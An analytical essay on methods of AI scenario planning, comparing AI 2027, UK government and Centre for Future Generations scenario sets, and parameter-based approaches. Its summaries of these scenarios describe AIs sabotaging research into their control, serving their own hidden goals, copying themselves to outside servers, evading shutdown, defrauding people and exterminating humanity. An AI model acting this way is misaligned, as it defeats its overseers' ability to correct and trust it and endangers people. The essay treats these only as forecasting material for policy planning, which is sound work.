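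An exercise takes four hours and involves 8 to 14 people. It begins at the point in the story, April 2027, when an American company has built an AI that codes better than any person and China has stolen it. The AI Futures Project chose to start there because it is the last moment that feels close to a robust prediction.

The story opens in mid-2025 and covers several months per chapter until the end of 2026. From January 2027 it moves month by month, and one of its two endings then goes year by year to 2030. The steps are shortest where the authors expect events to move fastest, although they have better evidence for the earlier period. They say that their forecast up to the end of 2026 relies heavily on extending trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. After that, AI speeds up its own development, and the authors become much less sure. During 2027, AI goes from doing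 most of a research engineer's job to surpassing people at everything. The authors think this could plausibly happen up to about five times faster or slower, taking between ten weeks and five years.

A panel of figures beside the text changes as the reader scrolls. At the end of 2026, for example, the leading American company has annual revenue of $35 billion, spends $40 billion a year on computing and needs 6 gigawatts of power. The authors call this company OpenBrain and its Chinese rival DeepCent, to avoid singling out real firms. The scenario therefore gives exact quantities but leaves open which real companies these would be.

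Separate supplements give the reasoning behind the forecasts of computing power, timelines, takeoff (how quickly AI improves once it can automate coding), AI goals and security.

### From automated coding to an automated researcher

The central part of the story runs from early 2026 to September 2027. It measures progress with a multiplier for AI research. A multiplier of 1.5 means OpenBrain makes as much algorithmic progress in one week with AI as it would in 1.5 weeks without it. The multiplier excludes gains from more computing power, which the authors think account for about half of current progress.

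In early 2026, a model called Agent-1 makes OpenBrain's research 1.5 times as fast. This makes the model worth stealing, because a rival who obtained its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) could speed up their own research by nearly as much. OpenBrain's security is no better than a typical fast-growing technology company's.

By mid-2026 China has about 12 per cent of the world's AI computing power, and DeepCent is about six months behind. China's leader begins to merge the country's AI research and builds a vast data centre at the Tianwan nuclear power plant. His intelligence agencies think they can steal OpenBrain's weights, but perhaps only once, so they have to decide whether to steal Agent-1 or wait for a better model. In the United States, a cheaper version of Agent-1 disrupts the market for junior programmers, and 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington.

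Agent-2 arrives in January 2027 and raises the multiplier to 3. OpenBrain's safety team finds that the model might be able to escape and copy itself to other servers, so the company does not release it. In February OpenBrain shows it to American officials, who are most interested in its hacking ability. China's leaders also recognise its value and order its theft. Their agents use an insider's credentials to copy about 4 per cent of the model from each of roughly 25 servers, which takes less than two hours. The American president retaliates with cyberattacks, but these do little damage because China has already disconnected its new data centre from outside networks. Both countries move military forces around Taiwan.

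In March, thousands of copies of Agent-2 help OpenBrain develop Agent-3, which can reason in long strings of numbers instead of words. This makes it more capable, but people can no longer follow its reasoning by reading it. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders, each working at 30 times normal speed. The multiplier on research progress rises only to 4, because faster coding does not remove the other bottlenecks.

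In April the safety team cannot tell whether Agent-3 has become more honest or better at lying. In May the government, alarmed by the theft, requires security clearances for everyone who works on OpenBrain's models. The company sidelines or dismisses employees who sympathise with AI safety, fearing they might become whistleblowers, so a measure against spies also removes some of the people most likely to raise an alarm.

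The multiplier reaches 10 in June. OpenBrain then makes about a year of algorithmic progress every month. Its overall progress is only about five times faster than normal, because its computing power grows no faster than before. In July it releases a cheaper version of Agent-3 to a hostile public. By August the American multiplier is 25 and China's is 10. White House officials prepare plans to seize other American companies' data centres for OpenBrain and to attack China's. China is interested in an arms-control treaty, but its approaches to American diplomats produce no agreement.

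By September OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human. OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies at about 50 times human speed and makes a year of algorithmic progress every week. Tests then suggest that Agent-4 has been quietly sabotaging research into how to control it. The safety team wants to stop using the model, but the company's leaders hesitate because DeepCent is only two months behind.

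That two-month gap shows how closely the technical and political events depend on each other. China stole Agent-2 because the model could speed up research. Without the theft, DeepCent would be much further behind, and OpenBrain could stop using Agent-4 for a few months without losing its lead. A scenario that covered only capabilities might include the same model in the same month, but it would not explain why the model stayed in use after the warnings.

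Most of the numbers are judgments, even though they look like measurements. Manuel's repost preserves an early explanation of the gap between a superhuman coder and a superhuman AI researcher. The authors guessed that people working without AI would need about 3.5 years, or 42 months, to get from one to the other. They then assumed that the multiplier would rise exponentially from 5 to 25 along the way. If *x* is the share of the work already done, the multiplier is 5 × 5ˣ, and the time needed is

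*T* = 42 × ∫₀¹ d*x* / (5 × 5ˣ) = 42 × (1/5 − 1/25) / ln 5 ≈ 4.2 months.

This is close to the five months in the story. If the guess had been ten years, the gap would have been about a year, and the superhuman researcher would have arrived in 2028.

The website's summary, also by the AI Futures Project, gives a multiplier for each later milestone.

| Milestone | Date in the race ending | Multiplier |
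|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | 4 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | 25 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher, far better than the best human | November 2027 | 250 |
| Artificial superintelligence, far better than people at every cognitive task | December 2027 | 2,000 |

### The two endings

In October 2027 a whistleblower gives the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*. After a public outcry, a committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4, and the story branches at this decision.

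In the AI Futures Project's race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, that serves Agent-4's goals instead of OpenBrain's. Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to politicians and generals, and in 2028 it directs the building of factories that produce a million robots a month by the end of the year. The American and Chinese AIs then negotiate a peace treaty and create a joint successor that serves the two AIs, though the public believes it will serve both countries. In mid-2030 the joint successor kills almost everyone with biological weapons because people have become an obstacle to its expansion.

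In the slowdown ending, the vote goes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain brings in dozens of outside researchers, who question isolated copies of Agent-4 and catch them contradicting one another. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and trains a replacement, Safer-1, that has to reason in English. Progress slows greatly, because Safer-1 has a multiplier of 20 and Agent-4 had reached 70. To compensate, the president transfers other companies' computing power to OpenBrain, raising its share of the world total from 20 to 50 per cent. OpenBrain eventually builds a superintelligence that obeys the committee, and the United States makes a deal with China's AI, which is misaligned but weaker. People survive and prosper, but a very small group controls their future.

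The authors wrote the race ending first because it seemed most plausible to them. For the slowdown ending, they started from the same point and asked what would most likely leave people in control. The AI Futures Project says in a note that this was harder because the team was aiming for a good outcome from a difficult situation. The authors don't recommend either course, though they think the vote to slow down is the better choice.

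### What the authors gain from detail

Lifland told AXRP that people often mention "some sort of AI takeover" without working out what it would look like. Anyone writing a detailed scenario has to work it out. For example, the team had to decide what Agent-4 would want. They didn't know, so they wrote out several hypotheses, which became the supplement on AI goals, and chose the one they considered most likely. In the story, the AI first pursues things such as knowledge and influence as a means to other ends, then comes to value them for their own sake. Lifland recalled giving this a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 per cent. The choice may well be wrong, but making it required the team to compare alternatives, which they wouldn't have had to do if they had written only "the AI is misaligned".

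Writing out the steps also shows which assumptions a plot needs. "AI 2027" doesn't assume that a superintelligence could talk anyone into anything, a claim many readers doubt. Agent-5 wins trust through ordinary lobbying and good advice, and "AI 2027" argues that the plot would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as persuasive as a typical corporate lobbyist. A critic who rejects superhuman persuasion therefore still has to explain why officials would not come to depend on such a useful adviser.

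Detail can also reveal that two assumptions don't fit together. The team spent some time trying to write a slowdown ending in which researchers needed much longer than two or three months to make AI safe. According to Lifland, they could not make it realistic, because with rivals so close they found no believable way for the leading company to stop for that long. The published ending therefore depends on a short pause being enough. Another team might think of a way to make a long pause possible, such as a treaty, but anyone who expects both a close race and a slow solution to alignment needs to explain how the leading company could pause for long enough.

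A specific story also gives critics steps to reject. The AI Futures Project offers $100 to anyone who finds an error, at least $250 to anyone who changes the authors' minds on an important forecast, and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario. The authors also point out some of the weak steps themselves. They say that if the first AIs to automate research still reason mostly in honest English, people will notice misalignment much more easily, and the story will be importantly different and more optimistic. A safety researcher can act on this by trying to keep AI reasoning readable.

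Lifland added that a story reaches more people than an abstract argument and makes the danger feel more real. These are weaker reasons to trust the content, since a vivid story can seem more likely than it is.

He accepts that detail makes a story less probable. The team tried to choose the most likely course on the most important matters, such as timing, misalignment and the government's involvement, and accepted that many smaller details would be wrong. This is a sensible compromise, but a reader of the main story cannot always tell which statements the team would defend and which it included only to fill a gap in the story.

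### The dispute over the timeline model

In June 2025 the blogger titotal published a long critique of the timelines supplement's model for forecasting when a superhuman coder will arrive. The model extends METR's measurements of task length. In the version that Manuel reposted, AI starts with tasks that take a person 30 minutes, and the length first doubles in four months. Each later doubling takes 15 per cent less time than the one before. A superhuman coder must be able to complete 80 per cent of tasks that take a person slightly more than a year.

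If "15 per cent easier" means that a doubling takes 15 per cent less time, then *n* doublings take

*T* = 4 × (1 − 0.85ⁿ) / 0.15 months.

A working year of 2,000 hours is 4,000 times as long as 30 minutes. That is about 12 doublings, which take 23 months. Counting from April 2025, AI would reach that level in March 2027, when the superhuman coder appears in the story. If every doubling took four months, however, the 12 doublings would take four years, and the coder would appear in 2029. The date therefore depends heavily on the assumption that progress accelerates.

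As in the OECD's accelerating class, the doublings add up to a finite time, so *T* can never exceed 26.7 months. If AI in April 2025 could complete only tasks that take a person one second, the superhuman coder would arrive just three months later than before. Titotal objected that the forecast depends too little on AI's starting ability and that the evidence for an accelerating curve is thin.

Lifland defends the curve by arguing that it must eventually bend upwards. If AI becomes better than people at tasks of every length, there will be no length at which it usually fails, and steady doubling never reaches that point. He also thinks that a system able to do a 100-year task needs few new skills to do a 500-year one. These are reasonable arguments for acceleration at some point, but they don't show that it will happen by 2027. Lifland called the shape of the curve one of the method's biggest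 limitations, along with disagreement about how long a task a superhuman coder must be able to do. In his original model, acceleration had a 45 per cent chance, steady doubling 45 per cent and a slowdown 10 per cent. In his later model, acceleration has a 90 per cent chance.

The authors have corrected some of their work. In July 2025 they moved the model's median date back by a year and a half, though they still considered 2027 a serious possibility. In December they replaced a graph on the website because they had generated the original curve incorrectly.

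Their main reply is that the story never depended closely on this model. According to Lifland, the team took its figures for computing power directly from the relevant supplement, and did much the same with the AI's goals. It finished the timelines and takeoff forecasts later, when moving the story to 2028 or changing the speed of takeoff would have required a lot of rewriting. The takeoff forecast influenced the spacing of the milestones, but otherwise the team used both forecasts mainly to explain its reasoning. The date came from Kokotajlo, whose median in early 2024 was about 2027. He thought AI was already good at most things except long tasks, and that a few more rounds of scaling up training might fix this.

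This reply protects the story from errors in the model, but it also means the model cannot count as independent support for the date. A reader who found a forecast of superhuman coders beside the chapter for March 2027 could easily have assumed that the authors calculated the date before writing the chapter. The evidence for 2027 was largely the judgment of one experienced forecaster.

The exact month seems to matter little even to the scenario's writers. Alexander's *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, summarises the scenario as reaching superintelligence by early 2028, although the story gives December 2027. Events could also happen in the same order if they started later, since China would have the same reasons to steal a powerful model in 2030. But a reader can't simply add three years to every date. Lifland thinks that if a superhuman coder takes longer to arrive, the later milestones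 will probably also be further apart. Governments would then have more time to react to each one, and the committee might not have to choose between safety and a two-month lead.

### What a single path leaves out

Even a well-argued path is only one of many. A government that prepared only for the scenario in AI 2027 might be ready for China to steal an AI model, but not for a world in which several American companies are equally strong or one in which progress slows.

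AI 2027 allows for uncertainty most visibly by branching into two endings. Lifland said the team wanted to work out what success would look like, and worried that a single ending would make them seem more certain than they were. However, the endings share every event up to October 2027, and both lead to superintelligence within months and to a deal between the United States and China. Neither allows for the possibility that AI will take longer to automate research.

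The tabletop exercises have a wider range of outcomes. Most end with superintelligence, but the AI follows human intentions in only some of them. China sometimes invades Taiwan, and a few exercises have ended in a third world war. These results show that the same situation in April 2027 could lead to very different outcomes, depending on what people decide.

Further scenarios can also change the earlier part of the story. In the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), OpenBrain enters 2027 with two strong competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, each only a month behind. The project wrote it after noticing at the start of 2026 that several companies were competing for the lead, whereas AI 2027 had assumed one would dominate. The project has since added a longer-range scenario, AI 2040.

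Other writers have produced detailed pathways. L Rudolf L's *A History of the Future* follows AI and society from 2025 to 2040. Joshua Clymer's *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years* describes a much faster loss of human control.

Each new path takes a lot of work, as the AI 2027 team found when they considered moving their scenario by a single year. Writers also tend to choose the futures they find most likely or most alarming, so adding more stories may still leave large gaps. The 2026 scenario fills one of these gaps, but only because its writers noticed that the real competition no longer looked like the one they had described.

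## The case for a small set of contrasting scenarios

Planners in business and government usually decide which uncertainties matter most to them, then write a handful of scenarios that differ in those respects. Each scenario can be much shorter than AI 2027, because much of its value comes from the contrast with the others.

### Crossing two uncertainties

In *Alternative Techniques for Mapping Paths to HLAI* (human-level AI), Gruetzemacher and Paradice (2019) attribute scenario planning's popularity in industry to Shell's long success with it. They report that traditional exercises produce two to eight scenarios. A less common technique, scenario network mapping, typically produces 30 to 50 and links them by cause and effect.

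The central claim of scenario planning is that planners should prepare for several futures rather than plan for only one. A common method is to take two uncertainties, give each two possible outcomes, and combine them into four scenarios. For example, a health service deciding how many radiologists to train might not know how well AI will read scans in ten years, or whether patients will accept a diagnosis from a machine.

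| | Patients accept AI diagnoses | Patients insist on a doctor |
|---|---|---|
| **AI reads scans as well as a specialist** | Few radiologists needed | Radiologists repeat work that software has already done well |
| **AI often misses things** | Radiologists check the software, because patients trust it too much | Little changes |

The health service might think the top-left future is the most likely, with a 40 per cent chance. If it halves its training places on that basis, it still has a 60 per cent chance of running short of radiologists. A gradual cut would cost more than necessary in that future but would leave enough radiologists in the other three.

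The two-by-two is quick and easy to explain, but it covers only two uncertainties. The health service's table, for example, leaves out the price of the software and who is liable for a missed tumour. Each additional uncertainty with two outcomes doubles the number of combinations, so five uncertainties give 32 and nine give 512, which is too many to plan with.

### Checking every pair of outcomes

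General morphological analysis is one way to reduce the number of scenarios. Fritz Zwicky developed it at the California Institute of Technology in the late 1940s, and it has since been used in fields as different as engineering design and creative writing (Álvarez and Ritchey, *Applications of General Morphological Analysis*, 2015). The analyst lists the parameters of a problem and gives each a few possible values. The analyst then takes every pair of values from different parameters and judges whether both could hold in the same world, a step that the Swedish Morphological Society's *List of Terms pertaining to Morphological Analysis* calls cross-consistency assessment. The analyst keeps a combination of values, one for each parameter, only if every pair in it is consistent.

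Ritchey (2022), in *General Morphological Analysis*, gives three grounds for rejecting a pair of values: they contradict each other by definition, they are highly improbable together in practice, or they conflict with a norm. Ritchey advises analysts to use norms with care and label them clearly. This is sensible, since a future that planners find unacceptable can still happen.

A small example has three parameters with two values each. Progress in AI is fast or slow, the best models are private or free to download, and the United States and China are or are not in an AI arms race. That makes eight combinations and 12 pairs of values to check. Two pairs look implausible: an arms race with free models, because a government would not let its rival download its best models, and an arms race with slow progress, because AI would probably not seem important enough to race over.

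| Progress | Best models | Arms race | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Private | Yes | Keep |
| Fast | Private | No | Keep |
| Fast | Free to download | Yes | Reject |
| Fast | Free to download | No | Keep |
| Slow | Private | Yes | Reject |
| Slow | Private | No | Keep |
| Slow | Free to download | Yes | Reject on both grounds |
| Slow | Free to download | No | Keep |

Each implausible pair removes two combinations. One combination contains both pairs, so five remain (8 − 2 − 2 + 1).

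With *N* parameters that each take two values, there are 2*N*(*N* − 1) pairs of values and 2ᴺ combinations. Five parameters give 40 pairs and 32 combinations, so checking pairs takes more judgments than checking whole combinations, although each judgment is easier. Nine parameters give 144 pairs and 512 combinations, and rejecting one pair removes 128 of those combinations.

The drawback is that a single mistaken judgment also removes 128 combinations. The example rules out every future that combines slow progress with an arms race, but two governments might well start a race because each wrongly believes a breakthrough is close.

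### How the UK reduced 32 combinations to five

The UK's first set of scenarios, the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), combined morphological analysis with expert workshops. Officials prepared it quickly in 2023 to inform the AI Safety Summit that November and consulted more than 70 experts.

The team listed 27 sub-uncertainties, from market structure to model interpretability, and grouped them into five critical uncertainties: capability, ownership and access, safety, level of use, and geopolitics. It then defined two extreme outcomes for 2030 for each critical uncertainty. At the low extreme of capability, AI systems only respond to requests under human oversight. At the high extreme, an early form of AGI acts without human input and sets its own goals.

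Five uncertainties with two extremes each give 32 combinations. The team compared every outcome with every other and eliminated the combinations that were particularly implausible or incoherent, which left 13. Experts then voted, and the team settled on five scenarios that it considered diverse and interesting enough.

- **Unpredictable Advanced AI:** developers release highly capable but unpredictable open-source models, and a mix of misuse and accidents causes serious harm.
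- **AI Disrupts the Workforce:** technology firms control capable but narrow systems, businesses automate jobs, and the public reacts angrily.
- **AI "Wild West":** many different actors, including authoritarian states, run moderately capable systems, and malicious use grows.
- **Advanced AI on a Knife Edge:** very general systems spread rapidly through the economy, and one may be too capable for anyone to evaluate fully.
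- **AI Disappoints:** progress is slower than many people expected, and investors look elsewhere.

The office admits that two extremes per uncertainty are an "unrealistically binary simplification", but says it restored the complexity when it wrote the narratives. Grouping the sub-uncertainties was also a simplification. The high extreme for use, for example, combines heavy everyday use with a public that feels positive about AI. But people may use AI constantly and resent it, and a planner who considered only the extremes would miss that future.

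### The June 2026 edition

For its 2026 edition, the Government Office for Science rewrote all the narratives and made labour displacement a sixth uncertainty, so that readers would not confuse how widely people use AI with its effect on jobs. The scores from 1 to 5 describe the plausible range for 2030, so even a 1 for capability means AI substantially better than today's.

| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
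|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The five scenarios follow three capability trajectories. Progress slows in the first two scenarios, continues in Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, and accelerates in Take-Off. Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy have sharply different economies even though they share a trajectory.

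In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028 because developers run short of computing power and specialised data. AI spreads at about the pace of electrification in the early twentieth century. A fall in the market value of AI companies holds back growth for a while but doesn't cause a recession. Only the most junior and routine jobs disappear. China, with its strengths in energy and manufacturing, begins to catch up with the United States.

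Capability is just as low in Open Frontier, but the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt, are almost as good as private ones. Businesses adopt AI about as fast as they adopted the internet, and Chinese systems become the standard choice outside the United States and Europe. Criminals and hostile states can adapt the open models too. Attackers use AI to run weeks-long hacking campaigns. Operators occasionally lose control of AI systems, which then gather resources and evade shutdown.

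In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at almost all cognitive tasks from 2029. A partnership between the American government and the leading companies controls the best systems, and the public gets access to models about six months behind them. The leading system acquired hidden goals during training. It now runs critical systems because officials who feared losing the race to China dismissed the warnings. Unemployment rises above recession levels, but the economy grows rapidly because the owners of assets spend and invest their gains.

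Six five-point scales allow 15,625 combinations (5⁶), so any five scenarios will leave gaps. In this set, AI that surpasses human experts appears only alongside the lowest score for security, so a department can't use the set to test a plan for a world where such AI is safe but has taken most office jobs. The scores are also less precise than they look. Slow Burn scores 3 for access in its narrative, but according to an annex, the office raised the score from 1 to 2.

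The Government Office for Science gives no probabilities because it thinks policymakers face deep uncertainty about AI, meaning they don't even know the range of possible outcomes. It contrasts this with risk, and argues that more data or calculation cannot resolve deep uncertainty.

That goes too far, because the office's own revisions after three years of evidence show that data can at least narrow the uncertainty. The office also could not have rejected combinations as implausible without some rough idea of their probability. A better argument for leaving out numbers is that experts would disagree about them, and readers might then discuss the numbers instead of their plans.

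The office also left out any new UK government policy. If a scenario already included a British law on AI and jobs, officials couldn't use it to test what such a law would achieve. Leaving the law out lets them add it to each scenario and compare the results. The omission makes the scenarios less realistic, and the 2023 report concedes that a government doing nothing before 2030 is implausible.

### Five scenarios with ten endings

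The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, used the same method but wrote its scenarios as dated stories. The five scenarios in *The future of AI* differ mainly in whether progress is fast or gradual and whether one actor or several dominate development. They don't fit neatly into a two-by-two grid. The two variables are meant to help readers navigate the scenarios, which the think tank built from many more variables.

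The Centre for Future Generations explains that its team began with 25 parameters and kept nine. It wanted parameters that would change important decisions and did not simply follow from one another. Each of the nine has a definition and is either true or false. "Automated AI R&D", for example, is true if AI can make the whole research process at least three times as fast.

The team left job loss off the list because they thought it would depend largely on how autonomous AI became. British officials instead separated job loss from adoption, and the contrast between Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy shows why that is useful.

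Nine two-way parameters give 512 combinations. The team checked groups of three values as well as pairs, because three values can conflict even when each pair is compatible. One rejected group combined a developer at least a year ahead of all its competitors, an American lead over China of less than a year, and no international safety agreement. The team assumed that these could not all be true while private companies led development.

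By the team's own definitions, however, they could. If a Chinese company were a year ahead of everyone, the best American developer would be behind China, and therefore less than a year ahead of it. The team removed this combination because it seemed contradictory, and so left out a possible future that European policymakers might want to consider.

The team grouped the remaining combinations into about ten storylines and showed drafts to 20 outside experts, none of whom worked for an AI company. The team had assumed that an arms race would lead to open conflict, but some reviewers thought the rival powers might settle into a long, tense standoff, so the team wrote both endings. The finished set has five scenarios with two endings each.

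| Scenario | Shared events | First ending | Second ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Good training data runs out and progress slows | A Bright Winter: investment collapses, but cheap and useful AI spreads | Decentralised Mayhem: criminals use a powerful open model for mass hacking |
| Big AI | A few American firms come to dominate with capable AI agents | The Agent Economy: European and open models give users an alternative | Silicon Blackmail: the firms suspend services in Europe in a dispute over regulation |
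| Diplomacy | An AI agent escapes, and governments begin to cooperate | Licensed Utopia: a treaty lets a few licensed firms build advanced AI | Unstable Pause: safety research lags and rivalry resumes |
| Arms Race | The United States and China run huge state-backed AI projects | Hot War: China invades Taiwan | Multipolar World: rival blocs reach a fragile balance |

In the fifth scenario, Take-off, automated research leads to artificial superintelligence.

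The stories have the kind of detail found in AI 2027. In Diplomacy, a company releases an agent called Nova in September 2027. A user keeps telling it to make quick profits from cryptocurrency, so it copies itself to rented servers through a security hole it had created months earlier. The copies collect about $140,000, mostly by fraud, before the authorities shut them down. The losses are small, but the incident leads governments to take AI safety seriously.

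Plateau has two endings, which depend on whether one training run succeeds. In early 2027 the leading company starts a training run with five times the computing power of any public model. If the run disappoints, AI shares collapse and companies turn to modest, practical products. If it works, a rival releases a similar model for anyone to download, and by December 2027 outsiders have removed its safeguards. Because the two endings share every event up to the run's result, a reader can see how much depends on that result.

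Each story proceeds in steps of a few months to a couple of years. By contrast, the British narratives mostly describe the world in 2030, with a few dated events and an outlook to 2040. The number of scenarios and the amount of detail in each are therefore separate choices.

| | One main path | Several contrasting paths |
|---|---|---|
| **Dated and detailed** | AI 2027 | The Centre for Future Generations' scenarios |
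| **Broad** | "Transformative AI is reached through comprehensive AI services" | The UK government's scenarios and the OECD's classes |

Writing scenarios that are both detailed and varied takes a lot of work. The Centre's project ran from August 2024 to April 2025. During that time, Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, released competitive open-weight models, so the team had to write a new ending for Take-off in which development is less concentrated. The team saved some effort by giving scenarios the same opening up to the event that separates them.

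### Why five, and what the vote discards

Morphological analysis does not determine how many scenarios to write. The British team chose five of the 13 combinations that passed its checks. The Centre for Future Generations says it did not aim for a fixed number but wanted no more than ten, to avoid overwhelming its readers.

There are good practical reasons to keep the number of scenarios small. A department that tests ten policies against five scenarios has 50 cases to consider, and with 13 scenarios it would have 130. The Government Office for Science also wants departments to use its scenarios as a shared baseline, which is easier if officials can remember them all. But very small sets have problems too. For example, if three scenarios differ only in speed, readers can easily take the middle one as the forecast.

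These reasons support using a small number of scenarios, but they don't show that the vote picked the right five. The other eight combinations were coherent enough to pass the same checks, and lost because experts found others more diverse or interesting. A dull future can still be likely, or have serious consequences if ignored.

The vote also did not guarantee variety. In 2026 the office merged Unpredictable Advanced AI into the successor to Advanced AI on a Knife Edge because the two overlapped. One of the five scenarios had been too similar to another, while eight combinations went unused.

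The Centre discarded some futures even though it considered them plausible. For example, it left out a world with powerful open-weight models and no large-scale misuse, because it thought misuse mattered more to policymakers and it wanted to keep the set manageable. It helps that the Centre says so, but a policymaker deciding whether to restrict open models needs to consider that world, since a ban would do the most harm for the least benefit there.

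Both organisations reply that no set can be complete. The UK office expects the future to combine elements of all its scenarios, or to move from one to another. It suggests that officials also test their plans against shocks, such as a failed policy or an unexpected event. The Centre's team says that it dropped variations that would not change a reader's decisions. This rule is reasonable if the team knows what those decisions are, but a hospital and a defence ministry would drop different variations.

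Comparing sets from different organisations may not reveal the gaps, because the same people often advise on several. Kokotajlo and Lifland of AI 2027 and Bullock and Qureshi of *AI Clarity* all commented on the Centre's scenarios. So did Hamish Hobbs of the OECD paper, who also advised on the UK's 2026 edition. Two sets may therefore agree partly because their authors had talked to each other.

### Whether readers treat the scenarios as equally likely

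If a set of scenarios comes without probabilities, readers may assume that each one is equally likely. They would then give the UK's slowed trajectory a 40 per cent chance, continued progress 40 per cent and take-off 20 per cent, but only because the office wrote two of its five scenarios for each of the first two trajectories and one for the third. If it had split Take-Off into a version where people keep control of AI and a version where they don't, readers would give take-off a 33 per cent chance without any new evidence. A reader who weighted the Centre's ten endings equally would likewise give Hot War a 10 per cent chance.

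The UK office can answer that it never meant its scenarios to be mutually exclusive. The Centre for Future Generations considered assigning likelihoods but decided against it because it wanted readers to take each scenario seriously and think about the decisions that could lead to it. Both are fair points about how to read the scenarios, but a department with a limited budget still has to decide how much to spend preparing for each, and its spending will imply some view of how likely they are.

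Leaving out probabilities doesn't ensure equal treatment either. Millett found that executives drift towards the scenarios they like, and departments may have more practical reasons to narrow a set. When the UK's Department of Health and Social Care adapted the 2026 scenarios, it used only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. It assumed advanced AI because it was more interested in how the health system would use and govern the technology. That may have been a sensible use of its time, but it meant planning as though AI progress would not slow, and scenario planning is supposed to discourage that kind of bet.

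A set's authors could reduce the problem without giving precise figures. They might say, for example, that they consider one scenario much less likely than the others but include it because the harm would be so great. Readers would then know that its inclusion didn't mean it was likely.

### Why the first British set had no good futures

The 2023 team included no largely benign scenario. According to the Government Office for Science, most of the experts it consulted thought governments would have to act to control AI's risks and secure its benefits. Since the scenarios contained no new British policy, the team concluded that they should all be difficult. It also wanted the scenarios to challenge policymakers. It described a positive future separately.

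This reasoning overstates the importance of British policy. The same report warns against exaggerating the influence of any single government. Even without British policy, AI could turn out well for Britain because of decisions made in Washington or Beijing, or by AI companies.

Policymakers also can't fully test a policy against a set of scenarios that includes no good futures. A strict licensing scheme may look worthwhile in five scenarios where AI is dangerous, but they would need a sixth, where AI is safe without the scheme, to see its drawbacks when it isn't needed. Members of the public who discussed the 2023 scenarios found it harder to imagine opportunities than risks, and a set that contains mostly problems will do little to help them.

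The Government Office for Science partly accepted this criticism in 2026, when it added a scenario called Augmented Growth to give a more balanced picture. In it, public services improve and AI is mostly secure. But the scenario also shows how hard it is to describe a good future without assuming British policy decisions. AI is secure partly because allies, including the Five Eyes intelligence alliance to which the UK belongs, have agreed on international safety standards. A department that wanted to use the scenario to decide whether Britain should join such an agreement would first have to remove the agreement from it.

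## The case for broad families built from parameters

The UK government and the Centre for Future Generations both started with tables of parameters and wrote stories for a few of the combinations. Other researchers define a scenario as just a combination of values, one for each strategic parameter, and treat the narrative as optional. Such a scenario is a family, because many different pathways would fit "AGI arrives in about five years and is easy to control".

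Corin Katzke's 2024 review for Convergence Analysis is a useful guide to this approach. He takes the term "strategic parameter" from Matthijs Maas, an AI governance researcher. A parameter can be continuous, such as the number of years until transformative AI, or discrete, such as the type of AI system. It can also be fixed for one planner and adjustable for another. For example, a Dutch regulator has to accept American chip export controls, while the American government can change them. Katzke therefore thinks no single set of parameters suits everyone.

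The main attraction of this approach is coverage. A table contains every combination of its values, including ones that no author would think to write about. Readers can also see which combinations a set of scenarios leaves out, which is much harder with a story like AI 2027.

### From three scenarios to nine

Korinek's *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future* (2023) gives policymakers three scenarios: business as usual, AGI in 20 years and AGI in five years. These scenarios combine two questions, although Katzke counts them as one parameter, the time until AGI. The first question is whether there is a limit to the complexity of the tasks the human brain can perform. In business as usual there is no limit, so people whose jobs disappear can keep moving to harder work, as they have since the industrial revolution. If there is a limit, AI will eventually reach it, and the second question is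 when.

Korinek reports that in a standard economic model of automation, wages rise at first in all three scenarios. In the two AGI scenarios, they then collapse as AGI approaches, while output grows much faster than before, because machines replace scarce workers. He warns that the model illustrates possibilities and does not predict them. Regulation or a shortage of chips could delay the change, and people may want to keep human priests and judges even when machines could do the work.

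A finance ministry can use the scenarios to test its tax system against a fall in wages, even though they don't name any companies or describe any events. Korinek suggests, for example, starting a small basic income that a government could increase if AGI arrived.

Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety*, which Katzke also discusses, uses a different parameter, which is how hard it is to make advanced AI safe. The company considers optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic cases and asks what its research would achieve in each. Methods for making AI safer might be enough in the first two cases and fail in the third. Methods for measuring safety would be useful even in the pessimistic case, where researchers could use them to convince other people that the problem has no solution.

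Katzke combines the two parameters into a grid of nine scenarios. Three of them may hardly differ from one another, since the difficulty of controlling AGI matters little in a future without it. The grid is useful mainly because it shows how the parameters interact, such as how the better timeline depends on the difficulty of making AGI safe. Someone worried about AI might prefer AGI in 20 years to AGI in five, because researchers would have more time to work on safety. But if safety turns out to be easy, waiting another 15 years may only delay the benefits.

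### 486 combinations, one parameter at a time

Katzke thinks planners can usually reason through whole combinations of at most four to six parameters, depending on how many values each one has. Hua and Belfield (2023) used five in *Effective Enforceability of EU Competition Law Under AI Development Scenarios* to study whether competition law would still work as AI advanced. Four of these have three values each: AI capability, the speed of development, the most important input and the number of leading developers. The fifth has six values and covers whether the developers are companies or states and whether they compete or cooperate. This makes 486 combinations (3⁴ × 6).

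Hua and Belfield avoided the problem by considering each parameter separately, which requires only 18 judgments. Their earlier article, Verfassungsblog's *Effective Enforceability of EU Competition Law Under Different AI Development Scenarios* (2022), shows how this works. Faster development weakens the law, because a fine that arrives years later can't bring back competitors that have left the market. The law is stronger if computing power is the scarce input, because regulators can measure it and order a company to transfer it more easily than data or skilled staff. A monopoly also helps regulators in one respect, because dominance is easier to prove.

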